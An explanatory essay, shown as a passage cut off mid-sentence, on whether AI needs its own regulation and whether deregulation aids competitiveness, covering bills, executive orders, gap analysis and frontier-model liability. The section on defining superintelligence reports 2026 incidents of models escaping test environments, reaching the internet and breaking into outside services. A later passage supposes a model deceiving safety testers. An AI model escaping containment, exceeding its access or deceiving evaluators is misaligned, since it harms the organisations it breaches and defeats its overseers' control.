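# Whether AI needs regulation of its own, and whether deregulation makes a country more competitive

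## What it means to regulate AI as a category of its own

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of legal duties that governments place on the companies that build AI systems and on the people and organisations that use them. Many of these duties are older than AI. A bank that turns down loan applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Other duties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, exist only because of AI, and governments disagree about how many of these they need. The disagreement became an election issue in the United States in November 2026, when more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

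The debate combines two questions. The legal question is whether governments should regulate AI in its own right or leave it to the laws that already bind everyone. The economic question is whether a country with fewer rules does better against its rivals. An answer to the legal question does not settle the economic one. Someone can think that AI needs no law of its own and still want existing laws strictly enforced, while someone else can want a new AI law because it would replace fifty others.

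### Separate duties, not legal personhood

Regulating AI as a category of its own means imposing duties on a product or a company because it involves AI. Aircraft and medicines are already regulated as their own categories. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority has certified its design, and a drug company must show a regulator evidence from trials before it sells a new medicine. These duties apply before anyone has come to harm. Aviation law gives an airliner no rights, and regulating AI in the same way would not give it legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and go to court under its own name.

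A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar takes the idea of regulating AI as its own category about as far as it can go. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until that department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress that received it.

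Some lawyers doubt that a legal category based on a technology makes sense. In the early days of the internet, the US judge Frank Easterbrook argued that "cyberlaw" deserved no more recognition than a "law of the horse". There are rules on selling horses, on injuries from horses and on the care that vets owe them, but he thought a course that grouped these rules together because they involve horses would miss the principles that unite them. In an essay for a law class at Singapore Management University, Terry Ng replies that almost every jurisdiction treats company law as a field, even though it borrows from contract, tort and criminal law. His reply counters Easterbrook's point about classification but leaves open whether AI needs any duties that contract, tort and criminal law do not already impose.

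### The terms

Generally applicable law binds everyone, whatever technology they use. A caller who uses AI to clone a grandchild's voice and get money out of a grandparent commits fraud, just as someone who imitated the voice without AI would. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, under President Biden, described this scam to the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Lina Khan on AI and More*. Khan said that companies often use a new technology to argue that old laws no longer apply, and that the FTC wanted to leave no doubt that those laws still applied.

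An AI-specific rule is a legal duty that applies because a product or company involves AI. For example, a law might require employers to tell job applicants that an AI system ranked their applications. An employer who ranked them by hand would not have to give this notice.

Both AI-specific rules and general laws can apply before or after harm occurs. Before-the-fact rules set duties to meet before any harm, such as passing a driving test, while after-the-fact rules impose penalties or damages once harm has occurred, such as the damages a careless driver pays after a crash. Drug approval is a before-the-fact rule that covers a medicine whether or not AI helped to design it, and a legislature could write an after-the-fact liability law for AI alone.

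The distinction matters because much of the resistance to AI rules is resistance to rules that apply before anything has gone wrong, above all licensing, which requires government permission before building or releasing a system. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such rules suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider lawsuits somewhat better, though causes are often uncertain and fear of liability can discourage development. They prefer what they call resilience, meaning preparation to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposed measures include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these would be AI-specific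 rules if a legislature enacted them, so even the view that AI is a normal technology can support some AI-specific law.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest model behind a leading chatbot. Because the most capable models change over time, a statute cannot just list the ones it covers. Drafters often use a compute threshold instead, which is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. A Utah bill of 2026 and the FRONTIER Act in the US House both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

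A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot also outdo the best chemists, lawyers and programmers at their own work.

That idea is difficult to turn into a legal test, and a single word can change which systems the law covers. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The Los Angeles Times account of the later bill mentions only systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Including "match" would extend the ban to a system about as good as a person at a wide range of work, which is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both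 versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

### Why the definition matters in December 2026

Some developers think they may have reached that level already. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Controlling AI has also become a practical problem, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several incidents disclosed in 2026. OpenAI reported in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It later acknowledged that the system had got into four other services. Anthropic reported three cases in which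 its Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. These systems needed only to be good at hacking, not better than humans at everything. Lawmakers are already drafting rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that a revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for it.

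On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It defines the new term exactly as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have defined. A spam filter plausibly fits, so a federal document from after September 2026 that mentions "Super Intelligence" may not be about systems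 that surpass people.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and has no penalty. But the order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress can adopt one. If it did, existing AI laws could apply to products they don't cover now, or stop applying to some they do, without any change to the duties in those laws.

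### Four positions, not two

With the terms in place, the four combinations of answers are easier to tell apart.

The trade group ACT | The App Association opposes treating AI as a separate category. Its *Antitrust at a Crossroads* urges policymakers to apply existing laws to harms from AI, and warns that capital and talent will leave for places with lighter rules if the United States copies European regulation. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, President Trump similarly attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. But on the day of the renaming order, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary commitment on controls and audits, which in effect treats AI as a separate category, though without legal force. Arnold & Porter note that the commitment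 is meant for every company training and deploying frontier models, and that it includes a statement that codifying the steps into law may make sense over time.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, also thinks fewer rules help, but it wants a national AI standard to replace the state ones. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including roughly $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it reflects the group's views more than it reliably predicts the outcome.

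Ng takes the opposite view of the economics but agrees that AI should have its own law. Ng argues that privacy breaches, biased outputs and accidents erode public trust, and that people who distrust AI are slower to use it, so clear AI laws would help society benefit from the productivity gains. Ng describes a mechanism but gives no data to support it. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has a similar but more cautious hope. Lau and colleagues describe its aim as curbing AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

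The remaining position, that AI needs no special category but competition requires more regulation, gets the least attention. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ali proposes breaking AI into its components and applying existing remedies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and Ali would use non-discrimination rules, interoperability requirements and, if necessary, forced separation of businesses to let newcomers in, as legislators once did with railway pricing. Khan comes close to this position in the Krugman interview but does not reject AI-specific rules there. Khan warns against protecting "national champions" and points to Boeing, which bought its last US rival in the late 1990s and, in Khan's view, probably had less reason to invest afterwards.

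### Four meanings of competitiveness

These parties are not all talking about the same thing. The App Association worries about capital and talent, CCIA and Ng about adoption, Ali about new entrants. A claim that some rule makes a country more or less competitive cannot be tested until it names a measure, and there are four that matter here:

- Share of frontier models: how many of the most capable models come from a country's companies, and how far they lead the best models from elsewhere.
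- Investment and start-ups: how much money goes into a country's AI companies, and how many new ones form and survive.
- Adoption and productivity: how widely firms and public services use AI, and how much more they produce with it.
- Military lead: how far AI puts a country's armed forces and intelligence agencies ahead of a rival's.

Limits on selling AI chips to China show how these can diverge under a single rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted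 H200 shipments to China. A bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Such a ban reduces an American company's revenue, which counts against the ban on investment. Its supporters expect it to slow Chinese developers and the Chinese military, which would count in its favour on frontier models and military lead. So a government that loosens both chip controls and AI safety rules in the name of competitiveness may be undermining that goal. Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator, made roughly this complaint in November 2026, objecting in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* that the country skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead.

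Licensing can also affect some measures of competitiveness differently from others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies increases market concentration. A licence requirement could therefore harm a country's start-ups even if the country kept its share of frontier models, with two or three large firms controlling them.

### Three kinds of deregulation

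"Deregulation" also covers several acts. The simplest is repealing a rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of the Biden administration's AI policies among the president's achievements, and the ten-for-one rule requires federal agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one. At the state level, Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law that relies on notices.

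A government can also decline to make a new rule, rather than repeal an existing one. The Utah bill mentioned earlier, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

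One government can also block another from making or enforcing rules. When federal law overrides state law, this is called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to override state law by order.

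The three acts leave very different evidence. An analyst can compare investment or adoption before and after a repeal, though it is hard to separate the repeal's effects from those of everything else that changed. A bill that never passed allows no such comparison, and estimates of what it would have cost depend heavily on who makes them. The effect of preemption depends on what the federal government puts in place of the state laws. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed turning this into a floor, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. In that form, preemption would add to the rules that developers face in most states.

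## Finding which harms existing law already covers

A government that repeals an AI-specific rule, or declines to pass one, relies on its general law instead. The effect depends on how well that law handles harms from AI. If people harmed by AI can already identify who is responsible, prove their case and recover some compensation, a further rule may add little beyond compliance work.

### The case for leaving AI to general law

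The case for minimal AI-specific regulation starts from the idea that law should target harms, not tools. Under this approach, which lawyers call technology neutrality, the law describes the conduct and ignores the means. Discrimination law already binds a landlord who screens tenants with a program, so a second ban written for programs would either repeat the first or, without good reason, treat that landlord differently from one who screens by hand. Petit and De Cooman (2020), in *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, add that AI imitates what people do, so a law about AI's behaviour tends to duplicate a law about people's. If a robot gardener causes damage while mowing a lawn, they see no need for a statute on robot gardeners.

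Prediction is also unusually hard for a general-purpose technology. A drug regulator knows roughly what a blood-pressure pill is for, whereas people can use one AI model to draft wills, write malware and teach algebra. Petit and De Cooman describe the Collingridge paradox, in which lawmakers at first know too little about a technology to tell its good uses from its bad ones, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. The paradox is an argument against both early rules and waiting.

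Rules written for one technology also become outdated quickly. Petit and De Cooman cite a proposed US regulation that would have limited drone flights to daylight and to the operator's line of sight. Companies such as Amazon already considered the emerging rules on drone delivery outdated. General law can also lag, because courts usually answer a legal question only after someone brings them a dispute about it.

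Compliance costs can protect incumbents. A company with 10,000 staff can spread the cost of a legal team over far more sales than a company with ten, so a rule that costs both the same amount favours the larger one. Established firms may also lobby for rules that suit them. Petit and De Cooman expect car insurers to press for compulsory driver insurance even for cars that drive themselves. But the two also think relying on lawsuits has drawbacks, because uncertain liability discourages investment and pushes it towards narrow products whose risks are easier to manage. A small firm might prefer a clear rule to a vague threat of litigation, though finding out which costs it more would require measuring both.

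Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, start instead with AI as a technology and assess its broader risks as well as those of its particular applications. The disagreement is older than modern AI, and its best-known version concerned the internet.

### The law of the horse and the reply to it

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) advises doing "by and large, nothing" about computer networks, and after that continuing to apply existing legal principles. Easterbrook's reason was that his knowledge of networks would be out of date within five years and his predictions were worthless, and he suspected that other lawyers were no better placed. Courts had not even settled on a general rule for how many journal articles a researcher could photocopy, and the Supreme Court had once split 4 to 4 on the question.

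He made three proposals: clearer rules, property rights where none existed (in internet domain names, for instance), and institutions that help people bargain easily, such as software that negotiates the terms for copying a file. All three were meant to help private parties reach their own arrangements. Because legislators would often assign rights to the wrong people, he wanted the first assignments to be easy to reverse.

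*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) argued that law constrains behaviour alongside social norms, prices and what Lessig called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the code. General laws often depend on architecture without mentioning it. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the assistant can see that a customer is a child. A website in 1999 could not, so the same ban protected children much less online. Similarly, a shopper notices a guard who follows them and writes down what they look at, and can leave, but online tracking is invisible, so people don't know to object.

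Lessig wanted collective action in a fairly small number of cases where private choices leave an important legal value unprotected, not a separate code of law for every technology. One such case was spam. Senders could buy ten million addresses for $100, and the blacklists that volunteers used against them also blocked ordinary mail from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He thought a labelling law would deal with the problem more directly.

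Easterbrook's modesty about prediction and his preference for rules that are easy to undo apply well to AI, but his reliance on bargaining applies poorly. An author and a reader can agree on a price for copying, but a rejected job applicant has no contract to negotiate with the company that wrote the ranking software, and a fraud victim never knowingly agreed to deal with a fraudster. Following Lessig, we can ask of any existing law which fact about the world it relied on, and whether that fact still holds with AI. Discrimination law relied partly on a manager whom a lawyer could question, and fraud law partly on the effort that a convincing impersonation used to take.

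### Five questions for a suspected gap

Someone who has to advise on a proposed AI rule can check whether it fills a gap by taking one harm at a time.

1. **Name the harm.** "Biased AI" is too vague. A qualified woman who loses an interview because of her sex has suffered a harm.
2. **Find the law.** Has somebody broken a duty that applies whatever tool they used?
3. **Find a defendant.** A court or regulator must be able to identify this person or company, reach them and make them pay or stop.
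4. **Ask whether anyone can prove it.** The victim needs evidence of what happened and of what caused it.
5. **Ask whether the remedy comes in time.** Damages for a lost wage still help a year later. They work poorly when the harm is larger than any defendant could pay for.

If the answer to the second question is no, the law lacks a duty, and a legislature may need to write one. If the answer to any of the last three is no, the duty exists but people cannot enforce it. A new prohibition would then achieve nothing, while record-keeping requirements or more investigators might help. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the US technology think tank ITIF, also goes through AI concerns one by one, and concludes that some need an immediate regulatory response and many do not.

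### A discriminatory hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a program to rank applicants, and it sends 30% of the men and 15% of equally qualified women through to interview. Existing law already covers this harm, since sex discrimination in hiring was unlawful before employers used such software. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) collects statements to this effect from Biden administration officials. Alondra Nelson, of the White House science office, said that generative AI in an employment tool would have to comply with labour and civil rights law. The employer can be sued because it made the decision. The software vendor is harder to hold responsible, because US agencies regulate such vendors at most indirectly.

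The claim is hard to prove. Each rejected woman sees only her own rejection and may not know that a program ranked her. The pattern shows up only in records that the employer or the vendor holds. In response, New York City prohibited employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. This rule is specific to AI and applies before the tool is used, but it adds evidence without changing what counts as discrimination.

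A program makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and can leave a record of each one, so it is much easier to audit than a hundred managers' impressions. This gives the city a reason to audit programs alone, although a defender of technology neutrality could object, with some force, that managers discriminate too and that the city should audit every selection method or none. On the last question, existing law works fairly well for a single applicant, because a court can award lost wages. It works less well if hundreds of employers use the same program, because a judgment against one does not oblige the others to stop.

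### A fraud with a cloned voice

The grandparent scam that Khan described gives a different result. Fraud law already covers it, so an offence of "AI fraud" would add nothing.

The difficulty is finding the defendant, because the caller may be abroad and using a false number. The company whose software cloned the voice is easier to find, but its product probably has many lawful uses, and people disagree about how far its responsibility should go. Petit and De Cooman discuss a proposal by the law professor Ryan Calo that would hold makers of robots liable for unsafe products but shield them from lawsuits over what customers do with the robots, much as US law shields gun manufacturers. Kolt (2024) sees a market failure, partly because organisations that build AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms it causes.

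The victim can usually prove that the call and the payment happened, but not who was behind them. The remedy tends to come only after the money has passed through several accounts.

Banks are often best placed to act on a scam in time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Israel, where the anti-money-laundering authority has told the institutions it supervises to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake gives rise to suspicion. The authority kept its existing reporting channel and made clear that AI-related suspicion was a reason to use it. Easterbrook similarly thought that cheap copying might justify more prosecutors but not a change in the substance of the law, and AI makes scams cheaper in much the same way.

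Hiring more prosecutors costs money, however, and people who doubt that existing law is enough usually point to weak enforcement. Khan said in 2023 that "there is no AI exception to the laws on the books", but this describes what the law covers and doesn't show how many cases anyone will bring. MacCarthy, who quotes the remark, agrees that current law applies to AI but argues that generalist regulators and courts are badly equipped to handle competition, privacy and content moderation in digital industries. He would create a specialised digital regulator, though he would not put it in charge of general-purpose AI.

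Petit and De Cooman suggest that the type of harm should decide how far lawmakers depart from existing law. They distinguish three types: isolated harms, such as a robot gardener spraying pesticide on a neighbour's cat it mistook for a pest; systemic harms, which predictably affect a large part of the population; and existential harms. One illegal call using a cloned voice is an isolated harm, but a million a week would be a systemic one, even though each call breaks the same existing law.

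### How many gaps there are, and how to close them

In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez reports finding fifty existing or future gaps in US regulation through a systematic review of academic literature on AI. He sorted them into four types.

| Type of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the technology calls for bespoke government action | 12% | A diagnostic algorithm that keeps learning, which regulators cannot easily test in a conventional trial |
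| Obsolescence: an old rule stops working | 20% | California's insurance discount for safe drivers, when the car does the driving |
| Targeting: a rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones | 26% | Drunk-driving law applied to a passenger in a fully autonomous car |
| Uncertainty: nobody is sure how the rule applies | 42% | Disagreement over which weapons count as autonomous |

Gutierrez concluded that few if any of the gaps require an overhaul of government, and that adapting existing policies could close even the novel ones. This partly supports the minimal case. But six of the fifty gaps (12%) call for bespoke action, and another ten involve rules that have stopped working or will stop. The percentages also treat every gap equally, so one about an insurance discount counts as much as one about the safety of a medical device. The count is weak evidence about frontier models,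 because his examples are mostly specialised systems such as cars, scanners and weapons, and he allows that future applications may differ.

If uncertainty is the most common gap, the easiest fix may be to find out what the law means. This is close to the Australian position, which King (2024) sets out in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate*. King had helped the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, draft a submission to a Senate inquiry. He wants regulators to show where existing rules cover AI and to run test cases that settle doubtful points. He thinks the government should amend or extend rules that fall short, and write new ones only if that fails. Any new rules should be technology-neutral wherever possible. He also wants regulators to compare AI with the human alternative, which has risks too.

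For the few cases that do need AI-specific rules, King recommends that Australia start from rules larger markets have already written. Developers might ignore a small market with peculiar requirements, but they must meet European rules anyway. The advice makes sense for Australia but could not work for everyone, because someone has to write the rules first. Complying with European rules also doesn't automatically protect Australians. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving the full risk documentation only to European customers. They also cite the opposing view, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself and so reach every market.

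King's plan depends on good regulators, which he considers one of Australia's great advantages. A country with underfunded agencies could adopt the same policy and get few test cases.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the American version of the argument. When lawyers filed briefs containing cases that AI had invented, judges punished them under ordinary rules of professional conduct. The body that oversees US brokerage firms issued a notice on AI that created no new obligations and referred firms to existing rules. Cato also admits that existing law can be too strict for AI, which supporters of general law tend to overlook. For example, transport rules that assume a human driver may keep useful vehicles off the road. Cato proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator suspends certain rules for a limited time, often with substitute safeguards, and watches the results.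 A gap check should therefore look for old duties that no longer serve a purpose as well as for missing ones.

### Resilience as an alternative to prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their preference for resilience partly on whether a policy would still help if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. Funding research on risks and setting up early-warning systems would help either way. Open releases of powerful models are a less clear case. If AI is a normal technology, openness spreads defensive tools and prevents monopoly, but if superintelligence is possible, openness could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing measures like this cautiously and being ready to change course.

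The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI's dangers emerge in ways that even developers do not expect, which he thought justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. By this measure, New York's audit rule is fairly ordinary because, although it applies before harm occurs, it binds the employer who makes the decision. Stopping a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it is much more extraordinary.

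Their main precedent is cybersecurity. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was better browsers, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, not restrictions on access to computers. They make the same case about biological weapons, arguing that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not an attacker uses AI.

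The proposal's weakness is that it needs funding. A government that cites resilience as its reason for rejecting AI rules, and then doesn't fund it, ends up with neither the rules nor the resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have underinvested in resilience and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Even on transparency and auditing, where they and their critics largely agree, they had yet to see concrete federal action.

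Critics also question how far the argument extends. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but only at first. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. So it is not a general case against AI statutes.

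### What happened when governments relied on sectoral law

Many governments have already tried to govern AI through their existing regulators. Schwab and colleagues examined the results in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, including Australia, Brazil, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. They call these middle powers because none hosts a frontier developer, as they define it. They found 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills directed at general-purpose AI. Of these, 25 governed a single sector such as finance, health or elections, and these contained 97 of the 382 provisions.

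The approach works best in finance. None of the five financial documents is a statute, yet the team classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable, because the body that issued them already had power over the firms. A bank in the United Arab Emirates, for example, risks its licence if it ignores its central bank's guidance on AI. A regulator with that power can act without waiting for a legislature.

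The same approach has two limits. The first is that existing reporting duties still apply only to the events they were written for. Banks must report suspicious transactions and companies must report data breaches, but there may be no duty to report an AI failure that produces neither, however serious it is. Some regulators, including Israel's, have adapted. India's cybersecurity agency now requires firms to report AI-assisted attacks within six hours.

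The second limit is that few sectoral provisions apply to developers. Only 25 of the 97 do, and only four of those call for an evaluation of the model itself, none of them enforceable. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. In the sample, only the EU has a binding duty in force for developers to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

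These figures describe legal texts and do not measure whether anyone obeys them. They also exclude court rulings, such as those in King's test cases, and general laws that do not mention AI-related harms, such as an ordinary fraud statute. So the mapping cannot show whether a court would hold a developer liable for negligence. It does show that sectoral regulators mostly govern the companies that use AI and seldom those that build it. If a model deceived its developer's safety testers, for example, a bank supervisor or a privacy regulator would probably never hear of it, because no customer would have lost money and no personal data would have leaked.

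## Finding what existing law misses in systems built to exceed human abilities

General law mostly acts after someone has been harmed, by making whoever caused the harm pay. Supporters of specific rules for frontier developers think this comes too late for the largest risks. The damage could exceed what any company can pay, and it could begin inside a laboratory before the model has any customers. Someone can accept this argument and still want to leave hiring, lending and voice-cloning scams to existing law, because the argument is about developers, whom sectoral regulators seldom reach.

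### Five premises

1. Capabilities are hard to predict before training. A developer chooses the data and the computing power, but learns what the model can do mainly by testing it afterwards.
2. Some harms are irreversible. A court can order an employer to pay lost wages, but no order can recall an engineered virus, or a model that thousands of people have already copied.
3. Harm can arise inside the developer before any release. Companies put new models to work on their own research before they sell them, and product rules usually start at the sale.
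4. The developer knows more than the state. It holds the test results, the training records and the logs of anything that went wrong.
5. A developer bears only part of the harm it can cause. A company can lose everything it owns, but no more than that.

If these premises hold, a government that waits for lawsuits will act too late and deter too little, so it should place some duties on frontier developers in advance. The second and fifth premises are the main reasons to act before harm occurs, and the others help determine what the duties should be. The fourth alone justifies making developers disclose test results and accidents. The third implies that duties should start when a company trains a model or first uses it. The first means rules should depend on what tests reveal, since the stated purpose of a general-purpose model rules out very little.

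No combination of the five justifies a ban on building the system unless one also believes that no lesser precaution would be good enough.

### The liability shortfall

The fifth premise is the easiest to quantify, here with invented figures. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But no court can collect more than the company has, so its expected damages are at most 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Liability therefore supplies at most a twentieth of the deterrence needed to make the company treat the harm as its own.

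The shortfall affects which safety measures the company would buy. Suppose a better containment system costs $200 million a year and halves the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. Society should want the system, but a company guided by liability alone would turn it down because it would save only $25 million in expected damages.

The one-twentieth figure is $50 billion divided by $1 trillion, so it doesn't depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Two people who disagree greatly about that probability should therefore agree on the fraction, but they can still disagree about whether it justifies a law. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million a year and the missing deterrence is $950,000, which would fund only a small regulator.

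Plaintiffs must prove what caused the harm, so expected damages could be well below the maximum. But executives have other reasons to be careful, because they care about their reputations and would have to live through the catastrophe too. A developer worth $1 trillion could in theory cover a trillion-dollar loss, but its shares would probably collapse just when victims needed the money. Compulsory insurance would pay for losses up to the policy limit and give insurers a reason to inspect the companies they cover, but few would insure a loss that large.

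The same $50 billion company could pay in full for a $10 billion harm, so the fifth premise supports rules about catastrophes but not rules about, say, labelling chatbots.

### From a 2023 proposal to the bills of 2026

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting so that regulators would know what was being developed, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

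In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety, and asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shares much of the 2023 diagnosis but recommends less restrictive measures. It warns of severe and potentially irreversible harms without proper safeguards, but notes that experts disagree about how likely they are. It also finds that the industry reveals too little about its safety practices and pre-deployment testing. Most of its recommendations aim to get information out of companies through publication duties, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting adverse events.

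Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular bill. They acknowledge that existing agencies could address some of the risks that incident reports uncover, possibly without any AI-specific authority. Anderljung and Narayanan reviewed the draft, and Narayanan has argued for much narrower intervention than licensing.

California enacted a transparency law, SB 53, that September. In the same month, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which goes further. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system,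 and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

By 2026, both parties had taken up the argument in draft legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Obernolte, a Republican, begins with a title on frontier AI governance and defines terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Unlike California, Sanders and Casar proposed prohibition. Between the two, several developers had supplied new evidence.

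### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking ability, offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that its skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This supports the first premise only modestly, since few programmers would be surprised that a very good coder can also break code.

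*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

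The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences.

How far the model departed from what forecasters could have expected is a separate question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by an independent research group, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. It separates two skills:

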